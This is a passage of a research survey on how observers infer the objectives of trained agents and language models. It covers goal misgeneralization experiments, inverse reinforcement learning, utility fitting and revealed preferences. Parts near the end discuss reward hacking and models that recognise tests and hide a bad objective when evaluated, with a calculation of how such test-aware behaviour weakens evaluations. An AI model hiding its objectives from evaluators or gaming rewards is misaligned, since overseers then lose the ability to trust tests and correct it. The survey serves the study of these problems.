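The observer gave the random path a probability of 0.08 of coming from an agent. Another path headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. For this path, the agent description with a single fixed goal scored 92.1, worse than the device description's 64.5 (lower is better). When the researchers allowed the goal to change along the way, the agent description scored 30.3. The observer therefore reclassified the same path from device to agent because the possible agents now included ones whose goals change.

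Langosco and colleagues checked their definition in a similar way on a 20 × 20 grid. They fixed a start cell s and a goal cell g and generated four kinds of path by hand.

| Kind of path | Rewarded cell | Route |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | g | Shortest path from a random cell to g |
| Goal misgeneralization | A random cell | Shortest path from a random cell to g |
| Capability failure | g | Random moves for 50 steps, unless it meets the shortest path from s to g and follows it |
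| Robust agent | A random cell | Shortest path from a random cell to the rewarded cell |

The method separates the two failures, assigning a probability of being an agent of 0.9999 to the misgeneralizing policy and 0.0674 to the policy with a capability failure.

This is a check of the formula on clear cases. None of the paths came from a trained network, and the calculation used the 2018 ε-greedy model of agents instead of the maximum-entropy model. Every candidate reward was 1 for a single cell and 0 elsewhere, and each accessible cell and the rewarded goal had equal weight. The candidates therefore included the misgeneralizing policy's real destination. The devices' only input was the type of cell in front of them, so they could not easily reproduce a route to a distant cell.

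### How much the priors decide

In the corridor, one can calculate how much depends on these choices. Suppose an observer watches the red-seeker in new levels, where it always steps towards the red object. She considers N equally likely rewards, only one of which fits. Her devices can see whether the red object is to the left or the right, and have one of three moves for each case, which makes nine possible rules. One of these, "step towards red", also fits perfectly. If both descriptions allow for errors in the same way, they predict every move equally well, and the probability that the red-seeker is an agent is approximately

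(1/N) / (1/N + 1/9) = 9 / (9 + N).

With two candidate rewards, for doors and for redness, this is 0.82. With nine it is 0.5, and with a hundred it is 0.08. Watching more levels of this kind would not help, because neither description is ever wrong where the other is right. Like the thermostat, the red-seeker is a borderline case, and whether it counts as having an objective depends on the observer's lists. A maze would provide better evidence, since a device that always steps towards red would get stuck behind walls, while an agent that wanted to reach red objects would walk around the walls.

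The agent that stands still is a harder case. Suppose it stays in the middle cell for 50 steps, and the candidate objectives are rewards for being in each of the corridor's five cells. A reward for the middle cell explains its behaviour perfectly. If the devices are three equally likely rules (always left, always right, always stay) with the same allowance for errors, the probability of an agent is (1/5) / (1/5 + 1/3) = 0.375. Orseau and colleagues instead gave equal weight to every way of dividing probability among a device's moves, which spreads the prior over many kinds of random behaviour. With that mixture, the probability of an agent is 0.84, and the agent would count as misgeneralizing, with the objective of staying in the middle. If the observer had considered only rewards for doors and redness, the agent would count as a device under either mixture.

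A richer set of rewards can therefore lower or raise the result. It reduces the weight of the reward that fits, but it can also include rewards that fit behaviour nobody would call goal-directed. If the set includes rewards for whole histories, only a low prior weight can prevent the trivial objective from being ascribed again.

Orseau and colleagues point out that if we avoid arbitrary lists by considering all computable descriptions and giving shorter ones more weight, the devices include a general planning program. Adding a goal to this program turns any agent description into a device description that is longer by a fixed amount, which limits how strongly any behaviour can favour the agent description. They also considered a prior that penalizes slow programs, but it may penalize devices for computation that is not counted against agents, and everything may then look like an agent. As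 a remedy, they suggest penalizing the length of the agent's goal twice as heavily.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on priors and takes a lot of computation. Training an agent on R and measuring how often it produces τ would estimate p_agt(τ | R) more faithfully, but repeating this for every candidate R is intractable. They proposed a plausible objective for each game-playing agent in the same paper without calculating the mixtures.

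Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, also name systems of several agents as a limit. In their example, two mice compete for one piece of cheese. If one mouse walks away, it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. The other mouse's best move depends on which is true, so an observer can't evaluate either mouse's behaviour without a model of how each reasons about the other. Methods from game theory can handle small cases, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

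Even with a single agent, the mixtures assume that the observer knows which part of the world to describe. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) proposes a framework for inferring which parts of an environment are agents and what they are trying to do, without labelled records of their observations and actions.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Later measures give a degree of goal-directedness instead of classifying a system as an agent or a device. The most developed is maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. MEG measures how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that the system pursues a utility function U than by guessing.

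For every level of expected utility that a policy could achieve, the observer takes the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a set of models of an agent with goal U, from incompetent to perfect. She then picks the model that best predicts the actual policy π:

MEG_U(π) = max over models m of E_π[ Σ ( log m(D | what the agent observes) − log(1/|D|) ) ].

The sum runs over the decisions D, and |D| is the number of options in each. In the simplest case, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model does the same. Its average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

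Multiplying U by a constant does not change a system's MEG, because the observer fits the level of competence. This solves the problem of scale in the maximum-entropy model. A system's MEG is also 0 for anything it cannot affect.

MEG can distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of competence in the corridor example. Each agent chooses once between the two ends, and 30% of levels are new. A third agent goes to the red door in familiar levels but chooses either end with equal probability in new ones.

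| Agent | MEG for "1 for a door" | MEG for "1 for something red" |
|---|---|---|
| Door-seeker | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Red-seeker | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Tosses a coin in new levels | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The red-seeker's low score in the first column and high score in the second show that it is competent at the wrong thing. This works only because the observer thought to test for redness, and it also depends on the mix of levels. In familiar levels alone, all three agents score 0.69 in both columns. In new levels alone, the red-seeker scores 0.69 for doors as well, because an agent that always avoids doors is as predictable as one that always seeks them. MacDermott and colleagues note that one can make the score negative when a policy does worse than random on U.

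If the observer has no particular goal in mind, she can take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions, such as those that a neural network can represent. A larger class can only raise this score, whereas in the agent mixture additional candidates take weight away from the rest. If the class is flexible enough, the trivial objective becomes a serious problem, because every deterministic policy has maximal MEG when utility is defined over its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over other variables, such as the states of the environment, though an observer who chooses these variables poorly can miss a real objective.

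They tried both versions in a windy 4 × 10 grid with a cliff. Making a policy more random lowered its MEG in both. When they enlarged the rewarded region, the best policy's MEG for the actual reward fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. But its highest MEG over the class stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest rewarded squares and so behaved as if only those were rewarded. A high score can therefore point to a narrower objective than the reward that produced the policy.

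A score can also point to a means instead of an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a distant variable only through intermediate ones, its MEG score for the intermediate variables is at least as high as its score for the distant one. MEG also doesn't compare a goal with a simple rule, so a thermostat that always switches correctly gets the maximum score for temperature, although it was a borderline case for the mixtures.

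### Other measures and the red-seeker

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid naming a candidate goal. They draw many reward functions at random, find a near-optimal policy for each, and compare these policies with others drawn at random. A policy's goal-directedness is

G(π) = P(π | drawn by reward) / P(π | drawn at random).

In practice, they train a classifier to tell the two sources apart and calculate G from its estimate. In small environments, the most useful clue was whether a policy kept returning to the same state. In a simulated taxi game, they altered 70 to 80 of a trained policy's actions so that it got stuck in loops, but its rating hardly changed. They took this as evidence that the classifier didn't generalize well, though they also questioned the definition of incoherence behind the test. Their measure can favour simple goals by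 preferring rewards that are zero in most states.

Xu and Rivera compare it with a measure by Kosoy that makes this preference explicit. Kosoy looks for a utility function that is much simpler than any policy that scores at least as well on it. A utility function that rewards a bottle cap for doing exactly what it does fails this test, because it takes about as long to describe as the cap's behaviour. But the calculation requires searching over all utility functions, and Xu and Rivera consider the most rigorous definitions hard to compute in realistic settings.

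Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask instead how fully a model uses its abilities for a given task:

GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return its abilities allow − random return).

They estimated each model's abilities from subtasks with toy blocks, then gave it a larger task that required them. In spring 2025, most of the eight models they tested fell short of 1. Models often measured a block's height fewer times when measuring was only one step in building a tower. This method distinguishes a failure to try from a lack of ability, but only for a goal that the researchers specify.

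Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also start with a given goal but examine the network's activations as well. They asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a grid. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They could recover a rough map of the grid and plans several moves long from the activations, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with them. Such evidence can help show whether an agent went to the wrong place because it was mistaken about the grid.

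The measures give different results for the red-seeker in new levels.

| Measure | What the observer must specify | Result for the red-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of Langosco and colleagues | Weighted lists of rewards and devices | Agent or device, depending on the lists; if redness is listed, the posterior favours it |
| MEG for one utility function | The function | Maximal for redness, and maximal but negative for doors if signed |
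| MEG for a class | Variables and a class of functions | Maximal, if the variables include colour |
| Ratio of Xu and Rivera | How to draw rewards | Could equal the door-seeker's, since the ratio does not identify a goal |
| GD of Everitt and colleagues | The task and the agent's abilities | −1 for reaching doors, if it is able to reach them and random choice succeeds half the time |
| Tests by Arghal and colleagues | The task and what to look for in the activations | Poor performance at reaching doors; activations may show whether it recognizes them |

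Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. For example, a mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and the observer decides which of these to distinguish. This is a serious objection to treating a score as a fact about the agent alone, but a weaker one to Koch and colleagues' original condition, which already made an objective depend on its usefulness for prediction. Two observers with different lists of possible goals can still test their descriptions on levels that neither has seen.

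Knowing an AI's objective is not always enough to predict its behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximize a known measure of success between 0 and 1. It has learned exactly what each treatment does in its training environment. It must then choose for patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed level. Given what an observer knows, the AI might expect the second treatment to score anywhere from 0.4 lower to 0.8 higher than the first. The observer cannot rule out either choice, because the AI's past behaviour does not determine what it believes about the new situation.

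## What experiments show about the objectives of trained agents

The corridor agents are imaginary, but researchers have since trained real networks that behave like the red-seeker. Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning. They modified games from the Procgen collection so that, during training, the reward almost always coincided with something easier to learn, and then separated the two after training. To show that the agents had learned a wrong objective, they had to identify a rival objective and show that the agents competently pursued it, because a drop in score alone would not have been enough evidence.

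### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives the only reward, which is 10, and ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random reachable places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

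The base objective is to reach the coin, while the agent's behaviour suggests an objective of moving right, though it also fits an objective of reaching the wall. To tell these last two apart, the researchers made the end wall permeable. An agent with the objective of being at the wall would stop there or come back to it. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

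The same test revealed a mismatch between two parts of the agent. The training method used an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates the reward still to come and is used in training to judge those actions. The critic's estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall. In a separate test on 950 images, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The critic had therefore learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. This shows that a network can contain a representation of value that does not govern what the agent does, and anyone who took the critic's estimates for the agent's objective would have wrongly predicted that it would stop at the wall.

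"Move right" doesn't fully describe the agents' behaviour either. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Their agents got the coin more often than that, even when every training level had the coin at the end. A reward with a large weight on moving right and a small one on the coin would fit the behaviour better.

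Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomization reduced it further. With 2% of levels randomized, an agent that always moves right would lose at most 2% of the available reward, so a small incentive was enough to reduce the failure in this experiment.

### Corners, colours and keys

The other three experiments used mazes.

| Game | Base objective | Training levels | Test levels | Apparent behavioural objective |
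|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze I | Reach the cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the upper right corner |
| Maze II | Reach a yellow diagonal line | Line in a random place | A red line and a yellow gem | Reach the yellow object |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collect keys, sometimes visiting chests |

In Maze I, agents still preferred the corner even when the cheese was not always there during training. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and enlarged the region step by step. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

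Maze II removed position as a clue and made the agent choose between colour and shape. The agent went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 cases, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. This is good evidence about the behavioural objective, but whether it counts as a failure depends on what the reward was meant to encourage. Training rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line, and neither test object is one, so the training reward does not settle which object the agent should reach. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only if the agent is meant to collect lines.

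The agent in the third game earned a reward for every chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. In the test levels half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. It also sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which show what it has already collected. This looks more like attraction to keys than an attempt to open chests that overestimated how many keys were needed. The researchers suggest that the agent may have learned this proxy because keys come up more often than opened chests, which makes them an easier signal to learn from.

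### Training on the levels with the most regret

If a few unusual levels can correct an agent, training should include a search for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that do this by aiming for low worst-case regret. An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. In the corridor, such an adversary would choose the new levels without any information about redness.

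The experiments used three grid games. In the first, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. The third is a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and the reverse in distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy costs reward. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and compared three training methods:

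- Domain randomization draws every level from the fixed training distribution.
- Prioritized level replay keeps a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly.
- ACCEL does the same but also makes random changes to stored levels, which lets it produce more levels of a troublesome kind.

Under domain randomization, agents scored well on the true goal in distinguishing levels only when those levels made up at least about 10% of training in the corner game and in keys and chests, or about 1% in the dish game. Agents trained with smaller shares still scored high on the true goal in ordinary levels, but in distinguishing levels they scored poorly on it and high on the proxy. An agent that had become confused, like the one that stands still in the corridor, would have done badly on both goals in the distinguishing levels.

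The regret-based methods usually selected distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the training distribution. In the corner game, all of these methods produced agents that sought the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL did so in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, but only when it used the exact best possible score for each level.

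Without that calculation, a method has to estimate regret, for example as the agent's best score so far in a level minus its current average. This estimate can be too low in the levels that matter. If the red-seeker has never reached the blue door in some corridor, its best and average scores there are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0 and the adversary does not select the level. Something similar seems to have happened in keys and chests, where high scores in distinguishing levels rarely occur by chance and ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization.

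The adversary must also be able to reach distinguishing levels. When training contained none, ACCEL could still prevent the failure, but only if its random changes could create them. The guarantee for worst-case regret assumes an adversary that can always find the worst level, and existing methods only approximate such an adversary.

Another result suggests that an agent's objective can be partly right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese in 122 different positions in a single maze layout. Agents trained with better methods or a larger share of distinguishing levels found the cheese in more of these positions. An intermediate agent therefore behaves as if its goal were the cheese in some parts of the maze but not in others, and neither "cheese" nor "corner" fully describes its objective.

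### Objectives left over from earlier training

The agents described so far trained on one reward function. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies agents that train on two in succession. The agents moved through small mazes and earned 1 for reaching an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, and −0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents trained on a single object. Another 96 started as copies of these and then trained on a second object.

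The researchers then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one each agent reached first. They used 24 kinds of object, including some in colours or shapes that no agent had trained on, and tested each agent on all 276 pairs, with 100 mazes per pair. Training had not determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, so its choices could have been erratic.

They were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object one score per agent and assumed that the agent chooses A over B with probability

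P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A))).

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each of the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. This is the kind of evidence that Koch and colleagues' condition requires, because the inferred objective predicts choices that the observer did not use to infer it.

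The scores also show that shape influenced the objectives more than colour did, and that crosses had the strongest influence. Features of the first training object kept some of their value after the second stage, even if the second object lacked them. When both objects shared a feature, its value grew, and the second object's new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have.

Shape mattered more than colour here, unlike in Maze II, where the agent chose a yellow gem over a red line. Both sets of agents learned from pixels with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. Which feature an agent pursues may therefore depend on the particular colours and shapes, so neither result supports a general rule about what networks learn to pursue.

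To predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers w, as many as there are colours and shapes. An object with features φ has the value φ·Sw, where the matrix S determines how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another. The method then simulates training. At each stage it adjusts w to increase

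J = P + τ·h(P), where P = exp(φ·Sw) / (1 + exp(φ·Sw)).

P is the predicted probability of reaching the training object. The entropy h(P) is largest when P is ½, so the term τ·h(P) stops the object's value from growing forever. Training to completion without distractor objects raises this value to exactly 1/τ, by the smallest change in w that achieves this.

A simple case shows how this produces the observed effects. Suppose all values start at 0, τ is ½, and each feature affects only itself, at the same rate for all features. Training on a red cross must bring its value to 2, so "red" and "cross" each gain 1. A black cross then starts with a value of 1, from "cross", and training splits the remaining 1 equally between "cross" and "black".

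| Training history | Cross | Ring | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then black cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red ring, then black cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent in the first row would prefer a red ring to a black one, although its most recent training rewarded black and not red. It also values black only half as much as the agent in the third row, which had not already learned to value crosses.

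The full method uses 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, including some that trained with distractors. It predicted preferences better than the alternatives the researchers tried, including one that considered only the last training stage. When fitted to agents with one training stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents. The researchers trained each agent once, with one kind of network and in one kind of maze, so it is not yet known whether the pattern holds for larger systems.

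### The base objective of a language model

Large language models go through more training stages than these agents, each with its own criterion. They first learn to predict text, then usually learn to imitate example answers, to give answers people prefer, and finally to solve tasks whose answers a program can check.

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch et al., 2024) describes the first two stages of language model training as imitation learning. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that could come next, and training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next in the text. This objective measures how well the model predicts existing text, so it can't be calculated for a new prompt that has no existing continuation.

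Preference training uses a reward R for whole responses, but it usually adds a penalty for moving too far from the model that the earlier stages produced. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, write its objective as

J(π) = E[R(o)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where o is a response, π_ref is the earlier model, and KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(o)·exp(R(o)/β).

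Suppose the earlier model gives a rude reply 90% of the time and a polite one 10% of the time. With rewards of 0 for rude and 1 for polite, and β = 1, the best policy is still rude 77% of the time. An observer who ignored the penalty would infer that the model's objective favours rudeness, when the model is optimal under a base objective that rewards politeness. She could avoid this mistake by comparing the model with the earlier one. The polite reply has become 2.32 times as likely and the rude one 0.85 times as likely, and the logarithms of these ratios differ by 1, which is the difference in reward.

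A language model therefore has a succession of base objectives, and later ones can depend on what earlier ones produced. A claim that its behavioural objective is misaligned with the base objective needs to specify the training stage. The persistence that Brown and Young found is a reason to consider every stage, since a preference that makes no sense under the final reward may be left over from an earlier one.

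### Recovering a known reward

The easiest way to test inverse reinforcement learning on language models is to train one on a known reward and try to recover it. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Insights from the Inverse* with two small Pythia models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to provide the reward. They then looked for a reward function that scores the trained model's non-toxic text above toxic text from before the training. The recovered reward was a weighted sum of the features in the original model's internal representation of a text.

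The rewards recovered from the two models classified test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% and 89% accuracy. As a further check, the researchers trained new models with the recovered rewards. In the smaller model, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. In the larger model, both rewards reduced it from about 24% to 22%.

These results show that behaviour can carry enough information to reproduce the effect of a reward. They are weaker evidence that the method could discover an unknown reward, because the researchers compared toxic text with non-toxic text and so had already singled out toxicity. Sixty rounds of fitting also produced 60 reward functions, and some that classified text about equally well assigned very different rewards. Some mainly punished toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. The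 researchers regard this variety as useful because a designer can choose among the candidates. But it is a familiar problem for anyone trying to learn what the model is pursuing, since behaviour determines only a class of rewards.

Bou and colleagues therefore infer a probability distribution over rewards. They compare responses to the same prompt from models before and after preference training. They assume that the later model's response has the higher reward, with a probability that grows with the difference in reward. They process the data in five rounds, each starting from the distribution that the previous round produced.

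The distribution narrowed from round to round, and the researchers tested whether this helped by using its average as a reward for training. With the average from the first round, the model hacked the reward, avoiding toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic or breaking off abruptly. Averages from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the original reward. A reward that separates the observed responses fairly well can therefore still be a bad description of the objective when another model optimizes it.

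This retraining test is better evidence than the narrowing itself, because the method approximates the distribution by treating the weights of different features as independent. In the corridor's training levels, for example, behaviour reveals only the sum of the weights on "door" and "red". If both weights start with a variance of 1 and the data supply a precision of 99 about the sum, the correct variance of each weight is about 0.5. The independent approximation gives 0.01, which implies near certainty about both weights even though the data don't determine how the sum is split between them.

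The method flags unfamiliar inputs. Its uncertainty about a text's reward rose with the text's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. But comparing the model with an earlier one mostly shows what the last stage of training changed. It does not recover objectives that both models share, which may include some that pretraining produced.

*IR³* (2026) also uses contrastive inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the objective that a model learned in preference training. It additionally tries to identify which features of the recovered reward correspond to reward hacking, so that developers can try to correct them.

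### Fitting utilities to choices

For most commercial models, outsiders know neither the reward nor the earlier versions. An alternative is to ask a model to choose between outcomes and to look for a utility function that explains its answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did so for 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented pairs of outcomes in both orders and gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), with

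P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Utility functions fitted the preferences of more capable models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of options contained a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems, some of them disturbing. By their calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

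To calculate that exchange rate, the researchers fitted a curve of the form U(N) = a·ln(N) + b for N lives in each country. If two countries have the same a but values of b that differ by 1, the exchange rate between them is exp(1/a), which is 2.7 when a is 1 but 55 when a is ¼. A model whose answers depend little on the number of lives in a question will therefore appear to have extreme exchange rates, even if its preference between the countries is mild.

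It is also uncertain whether the utilities govern anything beyond the answers to such questions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed the pattern of choices in seven models, for which fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write competition entries: essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without seeing what was at stake.

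| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make an effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, and larger differences in utility did not increase it. The other rows rule out some simple explanations, since they show that the models could write better, that the judges noticed when they did, and that the stated consequence could affect quality if it was harmful enough. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of motivation in other contexts.

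The preferences may still be real, since a model might favour an outcome without having learned to adjust its effort accordingly. The researchers also did not test the most capable models available. But the result shows that the fitted utility is a behavioural objective only in environments where a model answers questions of this kind. Calling it the model's value system assumes that it would also explain the model's behaviour elsewhere, and it did not do so in these writing tasks.

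### Choices that the model has to carry out

A model's choices may be more informative when it has to act on them. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) infers models' preferences from their decisions under uncertainty in particular tasks, and finds that these inferred preferences describe later actions substantially better than the preferences the models state.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. In one experiment, the options were a shorter and a longer version of the same task. For a given length of output, the models tended to choose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. In another, the models chose which of two questions to answer.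 They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome and strongly favoured "leisure" questions, which ask for the kind of text models write when free to write anything.

Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not easily explain many of these preferences. Developers want models that do tedious work and give honest answers, so they would have little reason to reward a model for avoiding either. This argument is suggestive, but the models' actual rewards are mostly secret, and the researchers could not test which stage of training produced a preference because they had no access to versions from before the later stages. A preference for abstract reflection might come from pretraining, from the reward or from a side effect of both.

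Some of the preferences may also have other explanations. A language model wrote the leisure questions, while people wrote the questions in the other nine categories. The models also preferred well-written questions in general, so part of their apparent preference for leisure may be a preference for the language model's writing style. As in the red door example, two features always occur together, here "leisure" and "written by a language model". Testing leisure questions written by people would help to separate them.

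### When a model recognises a test

All these inferences depend on a model behaving in tests as it would elsewhere. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that recent models often recognise when they are being evaluated, and that this could have influenced the study's results.

The corridor example shows why this limit is serious. Suppose every test corridor contains a camera, no ordinary corridor does, and an agent goes to doors if it sees a camera and to red things otherwise. Its behaviour in tests fits "1 for reaching a door" perfectly, and more tests in corridors with cameras will never reveal that it goes to red things elsewhere. Amin and Singh's experimenter resolves ambiguity by building an environment in which the candidates lead to different behaviour. If a model can recognise tests, that environment may itself alert the model that it is being tested.

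Tests still have some value if a model doesn't always recognise them. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a bad objective which it hides whenever it recognises a test. Suppose also that such a model recognises each test independently with probability r, and misbehaves when it doesn't. Passing n tests then multiplies the odds of a bad objective by rⁿ. At r = 0.5, ten passed tests reduce the probability from 10% to about 0.01%. At r = 0.99, a hundred passed tests reduce it only to about 4%, and at r = 1 it stays at 10%. Assuming independence overstates the value of repeated tests, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones.

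A model that recognizes a test can also distort an inference without any deception, if it gives the answer it thinks the tester expects. The questions that Mazeika and colleagues asked are especially vulnerable to this, since hardly anyone outside a study asks a model to compare two states of the world and reply with a single letter.

Wang and colleagues consider their results less vulnerable for two reasons. The models have to do the work they choose, whether or not they recognise the test, and it is far from obvious which choice a tester would regard as correct. The second reason is stronger. Having to do the work makes a choice consequential only if the model's objective concerns the work, which the experiment is partly meant to find out. But a model whose objective was to look good would have little basis for choosing between crossword clues and Roman numerals. The second reason does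 not apply to tests for honesty or obedience, where the desired answer is usually plain and a wrong objective would matter most.
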